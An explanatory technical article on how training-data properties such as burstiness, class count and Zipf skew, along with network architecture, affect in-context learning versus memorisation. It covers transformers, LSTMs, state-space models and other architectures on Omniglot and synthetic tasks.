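# How network architecture and model size change which training data produce in-context learning

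## In-context learning, the data that produce it, and the networks compared

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to answer a query from examples in its current input, with no change to its weights. A network that is given "dax red, wug blue, dax" and continues with "red" has learned in context, because the words are invented and training cannot have supplied the answer. The alternative is in-weights learning, or memorisation, in which the network answers from associations that training stored in its weights, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

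Early systems learned in context because researchers designed the training to produce it, reshuffling the labels so often that memorising them was useless. In 2020 Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a large language model, learned in context without such training. By then the field was moving from recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and store information about earlier items in a fixed-size state, to transformers, which can access every earlier item directly. The two possible causes were the new architecture and the training text, whose statistics differ from those of an ordinary labelled dataset. Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested both in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022).

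In work on language models, "in-context learning" can also mean the general fall in prediction error as a text gets longer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish this from learning a specific task from a few examples. They measure the fall by comparing the error at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with the error at the 50th. In the experiments on labelled images, the term always means learning from a few examples.

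### A task with two solutions

Suppose that training always pairs character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25. The network then reads this sequence and must supply the last label:

X 24, Y 25, X 24, Z 7, Y 25, X 24, W 311, Y 25, X ?

The network can find an earlier X in its context and copy the label beside it, or it can recall from its weights that X has the label 24. Both methods give the right answer, so the training objective does not favour either.

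Chan and colleagues built such sequences from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every sequence holds eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled query, and each class keeps its label throughout training. Burstiness is the tendency of an item that has appeared once to appear again soon, as names do in a news story. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight images. A second class appears three times too, so that the network cannot succeed by naming the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the images come at random from the whole collection and rarely include the query's class, so the network has to recall the query's label from training. The share of training sequences that are bursty is called p(bursty).

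Two tests then show which strategy the network acquired:

- The in-context test uses two classes absent from training, with four examples of each. One class gets label 0 and the other label 1, at random for every sequence. Scoring considers only the outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2.
- The memory test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context. The answer could be any label from training, so chance is usually about 1/1600.

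Labels 0 and 1 belonged to other characters during training, so the network has to override those associations in the in-context test, which makes the test a little harder.

### What the data did to a transformer

The standard model was a small transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters. Chan and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps. Raising p(bursty) improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation.

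The number of distinct classes in training had a similar effect. With p(bursty) held at 0.9, in-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which was reached by rotating and flipping the characters. More classes make each class rarer, which leaves fewer chances to memorise it. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the 1,600-class model memorised more slowly even at an equal number of exposures per class. The improvement at 12,800 is harder to interpret because some characters are symmetrical, so their flipped copies look the same but have a different label.

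Giving each class several labels favoured in-context learning on its own. In these runs, each character had a set of possible labels, and one of them applied throughout any given sequence. Variation within a class also helped, which surprised the experimenters. Twenty different drawings of a character are harder to recognise than one repeated image, but the added difficulty hurt memorisation more than it hurt matching.

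In all these runs the two kinds of learning traded off. They coexisted only when some classes were much more common than others. Under a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the class ranked x is proportional to 1/x^α, where the exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 all classes are equally common, and the transformer learned in context without memorising. Under strong skew it memorised without learning in context. Near α = 1, roughly the skew of natural language, one model did well on the in-context test and memorised the ten most common classes, but never the rare ones. The coexistence was somewhat fragile, because when scoring allowed every label as an answer, these models chose a label from the context less often than the others did. Chan and colleagues warn that the best exponent may differ under another training regime.

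*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) offers a reason for the trade-off. It analyses a two-layer transformer that can either copy from context or use a stored association, and proves that a memorising circuit shrinks the training signal reaching the in-context circuit by a factor that depends on the data. Roughly, there is little error left to correct once the model can answer from memory.

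The 2022 results also depend on when training stopped. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran a similar setup for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning rose, peaked and then faded, an effect called transience, while the training loss kept falling. More classes gave a higher peak and a slower decline, and moderate Zipf skew delayed the peak. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports a related pattern on Omniglot with 20 frequent and 1,603 rare classes, where in-context learning appeared first on the rare classes and faded as training data increased. Comparing two architectures at a single point in training can therefore mislead, because one may be further along the same curve.

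The strategy that replaces in-context learning may not be pure memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a hybrid strategy in two-layer transformers. The network used its stored link between image and label, but only when the correct label appeared in the context. It scored barely above chance on the test of memory alone.

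Burstiness is also a crude description of real text, where a passage may be more or less relevant to what follows. *Contrast Matters* (2026) replaces the bursty/non-bursty split with graded similarity between the examples and the query in language tasks. Similarity alone was not enough, because the model copied labels from the context indiscriminately unless the examples also contrasted with one another.

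### Attention and recurrence

A transformer's central operation is attention. From each item in the sequence the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The product of query and key measures how well item j matches the query at position t, and the exponential gives most of the weight to the best matches. Attention is in effect a lookup by content over everything in the context. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, point out that it does not compress the context. The network stores every key and value, so the memory and computation it needs grow with the length of the input.

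A recurrent network keeps a summary instead:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The state h holds what the network retains of the sequence. A_t determines how much of the old state the network keeps, B_t how the new item x_t enters the state, and C_t what the network reads out. The state size is the number of values in h. It differs from the parameter count, since a network may have millions of weights and still carry only a few hundred numbers from one step to the next.

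In *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024) write attention, state-space models and a simplified LSTM in this common form. The exponential of a product in attention expands into terms of every order, so attention fits the form only if the state has infinite dimension, and it therefore differs from models with a fixed-size state in more than efficiency.

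The LSTM, introduced in 1997, is the best-known classic recurrent network. Its memory c follows

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \bar{c}_t$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element and c̄ is the candidate new content. The forget gate f plays the part of A_t and the input gate i that of B_t, while an output gate controls the readout. The match is not exact. In a real LSTM the gates also depend on the previous output, and the readout passes through a nonlinear function. Sieber and colleagues drop both features to obtain the linear form. The GRU is another gated design of this family, and the plain RNN has no gates.

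Mamba belongs to the state-space models (SSMs), recurrent layers whose state update is linear once the input is given. In Mamba the current input sets the strength of the update as well as B_t and C_t. In the simplest case, Gu and Dao show, the recurrence reduces to

$$h_t = (1 - g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with a gate g between 0 and 1 computed from x_t. A gate near 0 ignores the new item and preserves the state, and a gate near 1 overwrites it. Gating therefore sets the speed of forgetting. With g constant at 0.1, about 18% of an item's original contribution remains after 16 further steps, the span of an Omniglot sequence. With g at 0.5 almost nothing does. Mamba can vary g from item to item, and it keeps several state values per channel where the simplified LSTM keeps one.

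### The induction head

Attention makes it easy to build an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it, so that a sequence A B … A continues with B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a network cannot predict from memorised training data. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier match and raises the probability of that token.

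*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) traces the circuit's two steps on item-label pairs. In the sequence above, the first attention layer copies each item to the position of the label that follows it, so the position holding 24 also carries X. The second layer matches the query X to that position and copies the label 24 to the output. One attention layer is normally too few because the query X and the label 24 have nothing in common until the first step copies X to the label's position. In the paper's simplified model, three numbers describe the whole circuit, one for each attention step and one for the output. The time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

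Two drawings of the same character are never identical, so the Omniglot task needs an approximate match. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models do match items that are merely similar. Their evidence that these heads produce most in-context learning is causal for small attention-only models and largely correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some support from a later experiment that switched off the induction heads in language models during a synthetic prediction task. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

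A recurrent network cannot look back at the earlier X, so it has to reach the same result another way. Researchers often test this with associative recall, in which the model reads key-value pairs and must return the value of a queried key. Performance can depend on what the network's gate reads. In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) compare gates that read the state, as an LSTM's do in part, with gates that read only the current input, as Mamba's do. They prove that a model with a single state value and a state-reading gate can solve an induction task of any length and vocabulary. With an input-reading gate, such a model fails on some task with a vocabulary of just three tokens and sequences of length five. This is because whether to store an item depends on whether the trigger came just before it, and the item itself does not contain that information.

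However, the proof covers only one bare layer, and complete Mamba blocks include a short convolution that mixes neighbouring items. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on induction sequences of length 256, and its accuracy remained perfect on sequences of over a million tokens.

### Architecture as a moderator

A moderator is a factor that changes how strongly another factor acts. Burstiness pushes a transformer towards in-context learning. If it does less for a recurrent network, then architecture moderates the effect of burstiness. The results of Chan and colleagues, who also trained RNNs and LSTMs on the bursty data, fit a two-by-two table:

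| Training sequences | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly bursty, many classes | Learns in context | Stays at chance |
| Not bursty | Relies on memory | No run reported; chance expected |

The effect of burstiness is the difference between the two rows of a column, and moderation is the difference in that effect between columns. The empty cell barely weakens the comparison, because a network trained on non-bursty data gains almost nothing from using the context, and its accuracy could hardly fall below chance anyway.

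Model size can be a moderator in the same way, if a larger model needs more or fewer classes than a smaller one before it learns in context. Some experiments on size use mathematical functions instead of labelled images, and the network must infer a function from example inputs and outputs. In these experiments, task diversity is the number of distinct functions in training. The task-diversity threshold is the number above which the model solves new functions from context and below which it falls back on the functions it saw in training.

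### Ability and preference

The word "stays" in the table is ambiguous. A network may score at chance because it lacks the ability to learn in context, or because it has a preference for memorising when that is an easier way to succeed in training. Chan and colleagues used fixed labels in their Omniglot task, which allows either strategy, so they describe the transformer's choice between them as a bias. To measure ability, an experimenter has to prevent memorisation, usually by reassigning the labels in every sequence.

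By that standard, recurrent networks can learn in context to some extent, though much less well than a network with a searchable memory. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM on Omniglot with five classes per episode and the labels shuffled each time. On new characters, the LSTM was right 49.5% of the time at a class's second appearance and 63.6% at the fifth, where guessing gives 20%. A network with an external memory that it could search by content reached 82.8% and 94.9%.

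Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?*, found that LSTMs inferred sine waves from a few points better than MAML, a popular method that adapts the weights to each task. On Omniglot, some of their training runs succeeded, but others never did better than chance. As these failures suggest, weights that let a network learn in context may exist even if training doesn't find them, and a proof like that of Zattra and colleagues establishes only that they exist.

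*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares transformer variants trained with fixed labels and with labels reassigned in every sequence. Some variants reused layers, either by applying one block repeatedly or by copying layers during training. With fixed labels and all sequences bursty, these variants kept more in-context learning than a standard 12-layer model and memorised less. With reassigned labels, every model came close to 100% accuracy within a million steps, and they differed mainly in how soon they got there. All the models could therefore learn in context, and the gap under fixed labels reflected how strongly they tended to do so rather than memorise.

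Researchers can also measure preference directly, using prompts for which the two strategies give different answers. In 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of two familiar characters in the context, so that X appeared with 25 and Y with 24, and then asked for X's label. An answer of 25 comes from the context, while 24 is the label learned in training and stored in the weights. Their transformer mostly followed the context early in training, but by the end it gave the stored label every time.

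## Recurrent networks trained on the same bursty data

The evidence that recurrent networks stay at chance on bursty data comes from a single experiment. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer in their Omniglot system with an LSTM or a plain RNN. They kept the rest of the system the same, including the image encoder, the label embedding and the loss on the final label. They also used the same training data, with 1,600 classes and p(bursty) at 0.9.

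The experimenters tested a 2-layer and a 12-layer version of each of the three types of network. A learning rate that suits a transformer may not suit an LSTM, so they ran each version 15 times with different settings. They picked the peak learning rate at random between 0.00001 and 0.1, and the warm-up (the number of steps over which the learning rate climbs to its peak) at random between 1 and 10,000 steps. This gave 90 runs, 60 of them with recurrent networks.

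Only transformers learned in context. None of the 60 recurrent runs rose above chance on unseen classes at any point in training, so the recurrent networks did not learn in context early and then lose the ability, as transformers can.

A network that ignores the context will score at the chance level of 1/2, but so will one that identifies which labels are present without linking them to the right characters. Identifying the labels would already help in training, because naming either of the two repeated labels in a bursty sequence is right half the time. A score at chance therefore shows that the recurrent networks failed to match characters with labels, but they may still have used the context.

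### The memory test as a control

A stronger tendency to memorise doesn't explain why the recurrent networks did worse than the transformers at in-context learning. In-context learning and memorisation traded off in the transformers, so a network that memorises more should do worse on the in-context test and better on the memory test. But Chan and colleagues found that the transformers matched the recurrent networks on the memory test or did slightly better.

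This control is limited because the memory test does not measure which strategy the network uses on bursty sequences. An LSTM could rely entirely on its weights and still memorise slowly.

The recurrent network could also have learned something like the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues later found in transformers, which is to use a stored label only if that label also appears in the context. A network with this strategy would answer bursty training sequences correctly but score near chance on both of the 2022 tests, so those tests could not have detected it.

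### From "never" to "cannot"

Chan and colleagues write that transformers show a "significantly greater capacity for in-context learning" than recurrent models. If "capacity" means what a network is able to learn, 60 failed runs do not establish the claim.

Each setting had only one run, and the failure of all 30 LSTM runs doesn't rule out a low success rate. If one LSTM run in twenty succeeded, all 30 would fail about 21% of the time. Even a success rate near 10% would be hard to rule out. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) later saw some runs of all three classic recurrent types learn in context at the same p(bursty), and attributed these successes to luck with the settings.

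The recurrent networks also saw only one kind of training data. The experiments that varied burstiness, class count, labels per class and skew all used transformers. Burstiness may have no effect on an LSTM, or an LSTM may need stronger conditions, such as 12,800 classes or a p(bursty) of 1, before the effect appears, and one data condition is not enough to tell which. Architecture would be a moderator in both cases, but in the second it would only shift the data conditions for in-context learning, and a different dataset might close the gap.

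The matching of the networks was approximate too. Chan and colleagues describe them as equal in depth, hidden size and number of parameters, but their own counts show a difference:

| | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, whole model | 331,639 | 297,719 |
| 12 layers, whole model | 831,479 | 627,959 |
| Each layer | 49,984 | 33,024 |

The last row is the difference between the parameter counts at the two depths, divided by ten. It also implies that every model has 231,671 parameters outside the layers that process the sequence, in parts such as the image encoder. Within those layers, the LSTM therefore had about a third fewer parameters than the transformer at both depths. The list has no count for the plain RNN, but at the same width, a plain RNN layer has about a quarter of the weights of an LSTM layer, because the LSTM computes three gates as well as the new content.

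Even with equal parameter counts, the LSTM would have had a smaller memory than the transformer. Its layers are 64 units wide, so the 12-layer version carries 768 memory-cell values from one item to the next. The transformer has 26,112 numbers in its keys and values by the time it reaches the query. This difference comes from the architectures themselves, so an experimenter could not remove it without changing the comparison.

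Results on other tasks also suggest that recurrent networks can learn in context. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs did so on text produced by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) compared a GRU with a transformer at predicting the next token from an artificial source. The two networks' errors fell almost identically as the sequence got longer. The GRU also showed the abrupt improvement during training that researchers associate with induction heads, although it has no attention and so can't form them. This is in-context learning in the broad sense that prediction error falls over the sequence, so it doesn't show that a GRU would pass the Omniglot test.

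### Training that rules out memorising

Recurrent networks had learned in context long before 2022, through a procedure called meta-training. The network is trained on many short tasks, or episodes, and the correct answers change between episodes, so memorising them doesn't help.

In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) gave recurrent networks sequences that each came from a different function. At every step, the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the answer to the new input. The correct answer came one step late so that the network couldn't copy it.

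The first comparison used 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two arguments. An Elman network, which is a plain RNN, failed to learn the task, as did a fully recurrent network without gates trained with either of two algorithms. With one of those algorithms, the fully recurrent network's mean squared error was still 0.21 after 20,000 passes through the data, while always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. An LSTM with six memory cells and six ordinary units reached an error of 0.038 in 1,000 passes.

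A larger LSTM, with 5,373 weights, trained on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, each defined by six random coefficients. With its weights then fixed, it learned each new function in context from about 35 examples. Its error on test functions (0.00068) was close to its training error (0.00061).

A companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), attributes the LSTM's success to two features. A loop with a weight of 1 preserves the memory cell's contents, and an input gate learns when to keep new information out. The LSTM it describes has no forget gate, so the factor f in the LSTM equation is in effect fixed at 1.

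After training, the network's memory cells held three continuous values when the functions came from a family with three parameters. The network had apparently learned to store a short description of the function instead of the examples.

Labelled characters offer no such shortcut, because no rule connects a character with its label and the network has to retain each pairing separately. Santoro and colleagues set this harder problem using their reshuffled Omniglot labels. They trained on 1,200 characters, plus rotated and shifted copies, for 100,000 episodes. In the five-class task, each episode contained 50 images, and the network had to predict a label for each. They tested on the other 423 characters with the weights fixed.

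The LSTM stopped improving after a class's fifth appearance, while the network with an external memory kept improving. A network with no memory stayed near chance, so the LSTM was using the context. Human volunteers, who could not look back at earlier images, reached 92.4% accuracy by a class's tenth appearance.

Santoro and colleagues then replaced the five labels with random five-letter strings, which made 3,125 labels possible. The LSTM fell much further than the network with external memory:

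| Labels and classes per episode | Appearance of the class | LSTM | Network with external memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels, 5 classes | 2nd | 49.5% | 82.8% |
| | 10th | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Letter strings, 5 classes | 2nd | 9.0% | 69.5% |
| | 10th | 25.5% | 93.1% |
| Letter strings, 15 classes | 2nd | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| | 10th | 12.7% | 95.3% |

The external memory works much like attention over a set of stored rows, and an LSTM operated it. When a network without recurrence replaced the LSTM, accuracy on five-class strings at the tenth appearance fell from 93.1% to 46.8%. This is probably because each label arrives one step after its image, so the model has to retain the image until then. The first step of an induction head solves the same problem by copying the item to the position of its label.

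*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) extended meta-training to tasks in which the network receives rewards instead of correct answers. In the simplest task, an LSTM with 48 units chose between two options, each of which gave a reward with an unknown probability. The probabilities changed between episodes but stayed fixed during each one's 100 choices. The network trained on 20,000 episodes and was then tested on 300 new ones with its weights frozen.

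On average, LSTMs with the best five of 100 settings lost less reward to poor choices than two standard hand-designed algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the optimal method, the Gittins index. The LSTM's performance dropped to chance when the reward signal was removed from its input, so it had been learning from the outcomes within each episode.

Another of their tasks is closer to Omniglot. Each episode repeatedly showed the same two unfamiliar photographs, and choosing one of them always earned a reward. The networks that mastered the task chose correctly from the second trial onwards, whichever photograph they had tried first, even with photographs absent from training. Success depended heavily on the random starting point. With the best settings, 26% of runs with a single LSTM and 43% of runs with two stacked LSTMs reached the maximum score. The 2022 comparison used only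 one run per setting, which could easily miss an ability that appears this irregularly.

The review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) cites several of these experiments to argue that meta-training can make any sequence model learn in context. Meta-training doesn't always do so in practice, as with the ungated networks that failed in 2001.

### Why the two kinds of training give different results

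The meta-training results show that an LSTM can match new images to labels at least moderately well, and that ordinary gradient training can find weights that do this. Those weights would also have given a low loss on the bursty sequences of Chan and colleagues, but so would memorising the labels. Every LSTM in their 2022 sweep failed to learn in context. Together, the results suggest that LSTMs and transformers learn different things when both in-context matching and memorisation fit the training data.

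Limited memory capacity alone is unlikely to explain the recurrent networks' failure. The 2022 in-context test involves only two classes, and the LSTM of Santoro and colleagues performed far better than chance on a task with five.

However, the two experiments differ in more than the labels. In 2016 the LSTM predicted a label for each of 50 images per episode, whereas in 2022 it predicted only one label per sequence, chosen from about 1,600. The 2016 LSTM therefore got much more practice at matching, which could explain part of the difference in results. The networks and image encoders also differed. A cleaner test would be to train the same recurrent networks with fixed and with reassigned labels, as Kapl and colleagues did with transformer variants.

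The case is weaker for the plain RNN, since the ungated networks of Hochreiter and colleagues failed even when memorising could not help. Lee and colleagues have since trained plain RNNs that learn in context on tasks that memorising cannot solve, so plain RNNs can learn in context too, but the ability seems harder to train.

Competition between memorisation and in-context learning could produce this pattern. *Invariant Learning Dynamics* showed, for a small transformer, that memorisation weakens the training signal for in-context learning. If the same holds in recurrent networks, they could memorise before they learn to match, either because they memorise quickly or because they are slow to learn matching. They scored no better than the transformers on the memory test, which counts against fast memorising. Slow matching fits better with the LSTM's modest accuracy in the 2016 experiment,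 where it could not rely on memorising. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

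## Thirteen architectures under different levels of burstiness

Unlike Chan and colleagues, who gave recurrent networks only one mixture of data, Lee and colleagues varied the burstiness as well as the network. They trained thirteen architectures on the Omniglot task with p(bursty) at 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1:

- Three recurrent networks: the plain RNN, the LSTM and the GRU.
- Two convolutional networks, LightConv and DynamicConv, in which each output is a weighted sum of the items in a fixed window. LightConv uses the same weights at every position, while DynamicConv computes new weights from the current item.
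- Four state-space models or designs inspired by them: S4, H3, Hyena and Mamba. S4 is the oldest, and the other three each narrowed its gap with transformers on language.
- RetNet and RWKV, which grew out of linear attention, a simplified attention that a network can compute step by step like a recurrence.
- Two transformers, one built like GPT-2 and one like Llama 2. The names refer only to the designs, since the experimenters trained every model from scratch.

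Each architecture had 27 runs at each level of burstiness, one for each combination of three learning rates (0.001, 0.0003 and 0.0001), three depths (4, 8 and 12 layers) and three random seeds. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. All layers were 64 units wide, which made some architectures much smaller than others. The largest GRU had 200,000 parameters, while the largest RetNet had 530,000. The experimenters therefore added versions of the smaller architectures enlarged to about 500,000 parameters, which brought the total to 1,512 runs.

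Lee and colleagues used the 2022 in-context test, which has two unseen classes, so chance is 1/2. They ran no memory test. Every run reached near-perfect accuracy on its training data, so they inferred that a run at chance on unseen classes had memorised. That is reasonable, but when every training sequence is bursty, the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues found in transformers would produce the same results.

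### Average results

| p(bursty) | Architectures that learned in context on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | Llama2, Hyena |
| 0.9 | Llama2, Hyena, GPT2, Mamba, H3, RWKV |
| 1 | The same six |

The amount of burstiness needed for in-context learning depended on the architecture. Llama2 and Hyena learned in context when half the training sequences were bursty, while GPT2, Mamba, H3 and RWKV needed somewhere between half and nine-tenths. The other seven (RetNet, S4, both convolutional networks and all three recurrent networks) mostly memorised even when every sequence was bursty. Parameter count does not explain the split, because RetNet was the largest model and still mostly memorised.

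More burstiness also made in-context learning stronger and more lasting. At a burstiness of 0.5, Llama2's average accuracy peaked at 0.77 and then fell to 0.62, and Hyena's fell from 0.70 to 0.65. When all sequences were bursty, average accuracy at the end of training was 0.94 for Llama2, 0.90 for Hyena, 0.89 for GPT2 and 0.77 for H3.

According to Lee and colleagues, the successful architectures began to learn in context within 10,000 steps when all sequences were bursty, whereas the recurrent networks and RetNet took more than 30,000 steps in the few runs where they succeeded. RetNet succeeded in 2 of 108 runs. Those 108 runs appear to cover all four levels of burstiness, including 27 runs without bursty sequences, where success was not expected, so a fairer rate is about 2 in 81.

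### The best runs

The picture changes if one looks only at the run with the highest validation accuracy for each architecture. At a p(bursty) of 0.9, the level used in 2022, readings taken every 10,000 steps gave these accuracies on unseen classes:

| Architecture | Highest reading | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hyena | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| GPT2 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Mamba | 0.94 | 0.93 |
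| H3 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RetNet | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GRU | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| RWKV | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| RNN | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| S4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| DynamicConv | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LightConv | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With no bursty sequences, the best runs scored between 0.46 and 0.54, so small departures from 0.5 mean little. By that standard, S4 and the two convolutional networks had learned almost nothing at a burstiness level of 0.9. When every sequence was bursty, S4's best run reached 0.70 after 70,000 steps, DynamicConv's 0.57 and LightConv's 0.48. Lee and colleagues conclude that every architecture except LightConv can learn this task in context, though the evidence for DynamicConv is weak. They suspect that LightConv failed because its weights do not change with the input.

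All three recurrent networks did better than chance at a p(bursty) of 0.9, which contradicts the null result of Chan and colleagues, though only mildly. The LSTM and the plain RNN, the two types in the 2022 experiment, reached only 0.67 and 0.68 in their best runs. The strong recurrent result came from the GRU, which was also the only one of the three whose best run was well above chance at a p(bursty) of 0.5, with a peak of 0.69. Lee and colleagues also kept to learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, while Chan and colleagues spread theirs over four orders of magnitude, so fewer of their runs may have had a workable rate.

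The last column of the table shows that transience also occurs in recurrent networks. The RNN and LSTM peaked after 30,000 steps and were back at chance by the end of training, and the GRU lost most of its gain. An experimenter who tested only the finished models would have reported another null result for the LSTM. In-context learning lasted longer when all the training sequences were bursty. The GRU's best run was still at 0.87 after 70,000 steps, by which time its counterpart at a burstiness of 0.9 had dropped to 0.60.

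### Why the average and the best run disagree

An average over many settings estimates how an architecture tends to do when nobody has tuned it for the task. A best run shows whether ordinary training can find an in-context solution at all. If every run either stays at chance or reaches some accuracy a, and a share s of the runs succeed, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = 0.5 + s\,(a - 0.5)$$

When trained only on bursty sequences, H3 had an average of 0.77 and a best run of 0.94 after 70,000 steps. If we assume that each run either matches the best one or stays at chance (0.5), about 60% of H3's runs succeeded. Llama2 had an average of 0.94 and a best run of 0.96, so nearly all of its runs succeeded. RetNet's best run reached 0.88, but if only one run in 27 did so, the average would be 0.51, which looks like chance on a graph. RetNet can therefore look like a memoriser in a plot of averages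 and a competent in-context learner in a plot of best runs.

Both the average and the best score depend on which runs the sweep includes. Adding unsuitable learning rates lowers the average, while adding runs of any kind can raise the best score but not lower it. Kapl and colleagues found that in-context accuracy emerged earlier in a standard 4-layer transformer than in a 12-layer one, so an average over 4, 8 and 12 layers at a fixed step mixes models at different points on their learning curves. The average is more relevant to the question of which data lead a network to learn in context, provided the settings suit every architecture about equally well, which three learning rates cannot guarantee.

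### Tasks that memorising cannot solve

Lee and colleagues also ran three tasks that help to separate ability from preference, because each prompt contained a new problem. The tasks were associative recall, linear regression and classification. In linear regression the network inferred a linear function from input-output pairs, and in classification it assigned points to clusters whose centres changed with every prompt. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and training prompts contained 32 examples.

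All thirteen architectures learned the easiest versions. In recall with 20 symbols, every architecture's best run was right at least 96% of the time on the last example. The harder versions separated them. These are the accuracies for recall with 40 symbols:

| Architecture | Best run | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RetNet | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mamba | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT2 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
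| Hyena | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| H3 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| RWKV | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| GRU | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| S4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| DynamicConv | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| LightConv | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RNN | 0.40 | 0.11 |

A score of 0.80 is close to the ceiling, since the prompt does not always contain the queried symbol's partner.

The LSTM's best run came near that ceiling, but its average was 0.16. There was nothing to memorise, so memorising cannot explain the low average. Most LSTM runs failed to learn the lookup, and Lee and colleagues say that the good recurrent results depended on "a few lucky combinations of hyperparameters". The average LSTM may have failed on bursty Omniglot for the same reason, so that failure is weak evidence that LSTMs tend to memorise rather than learn in context.

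RetNet is the clearer example of a preference. Its average on the hardest recall task equalled that of the best transformers, yet it almost never learned in context when fixed labels allowed it to memorise. However, on the hardest classification task, with eight clusters, RetNet averaged 0.37, against about 0.53 for Mamba, RWKV and Llama2. Matching noisy points resembles matching handwritten characters more than looking up identical symbols does, so part of RetNet's trouble with Omniglot could be difficulty with approximate matches. On the easier classification tasks, though, it did as well as any of those three.

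The best runs on the hardest regression task, with 20-dimensional inputs, divided the architectures similarly. A network that has seen no examples has a mean squared error of about 20. Both transformers, Mamba and RetNet reduced the error almost to zero, matching ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The LSTM reached 4.4 and the RNN 8.1. Adding noise to the outputs left the ranking much the same.

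The ranking of architectures partly reversed on prompts longer than any in training. In the recall task with 20 symbols, the best Llama2 run fell from 100% accuracy with 32 examples to 5% with 1,024, and Mamba's fell to 27%, while the LSTM stayed at 99%. Lee and colleagues suggest that networks that favour recent items discard distant ones that would reduce their accuracy. GPT2 was bound to fail on these prompts because it learns a separate vector for each position, and the vectors for later positions were never trained. Lee and colleagues conclude that no architecture was consistent across all tasks.

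### Two transformers and their position codes

Llama2 learned in context at a p(bursty) of 0.5 and GPT2 did not, although both are transformers. Whether a model is a transformer or a recurrent network therefore does not fully determine whether it learns in context at a given level of burstiness.

The two designs differ mainly in their activation functions and in how they represent position. GPT2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Llama2 uses rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that their dot product depends on how far apart the two items are. Lee and colleagues guess that rotary encoding encourages in-context learning more strongly. This fits what is known about induction heads, whose first step copies each item to the next position. Rotary encoding makes "one position back" the same relation everywhere in the sequence,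 whereas a network with learned absolute positions has to learn it separately for each position.

The same paper compared five position-encoding options (learned, rotary, sinusoidal, a distance penalty called ALiBi, and none) in otherwise identical transformers. On prompts of the length used in training, all five did almost equally well on the three tasks in which memorising is useless. The comparison left out the Omniglot task, where the network can either memorise or learn from the prompt, so it did not test the guess directly.

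However, GPT2 averaged 0.24 and Llama2 0.52 on the classification task with eight clusters, a gap much like the one on Omniglot. When the experimenters changed only the position code, learned positions averaged 0.51 and rotary encoding 0.54, so position codes explain little of the gap on that task. Some other feature of the GPT2 design must be responsible, and it could have held GPT2 back on Omniglot too.

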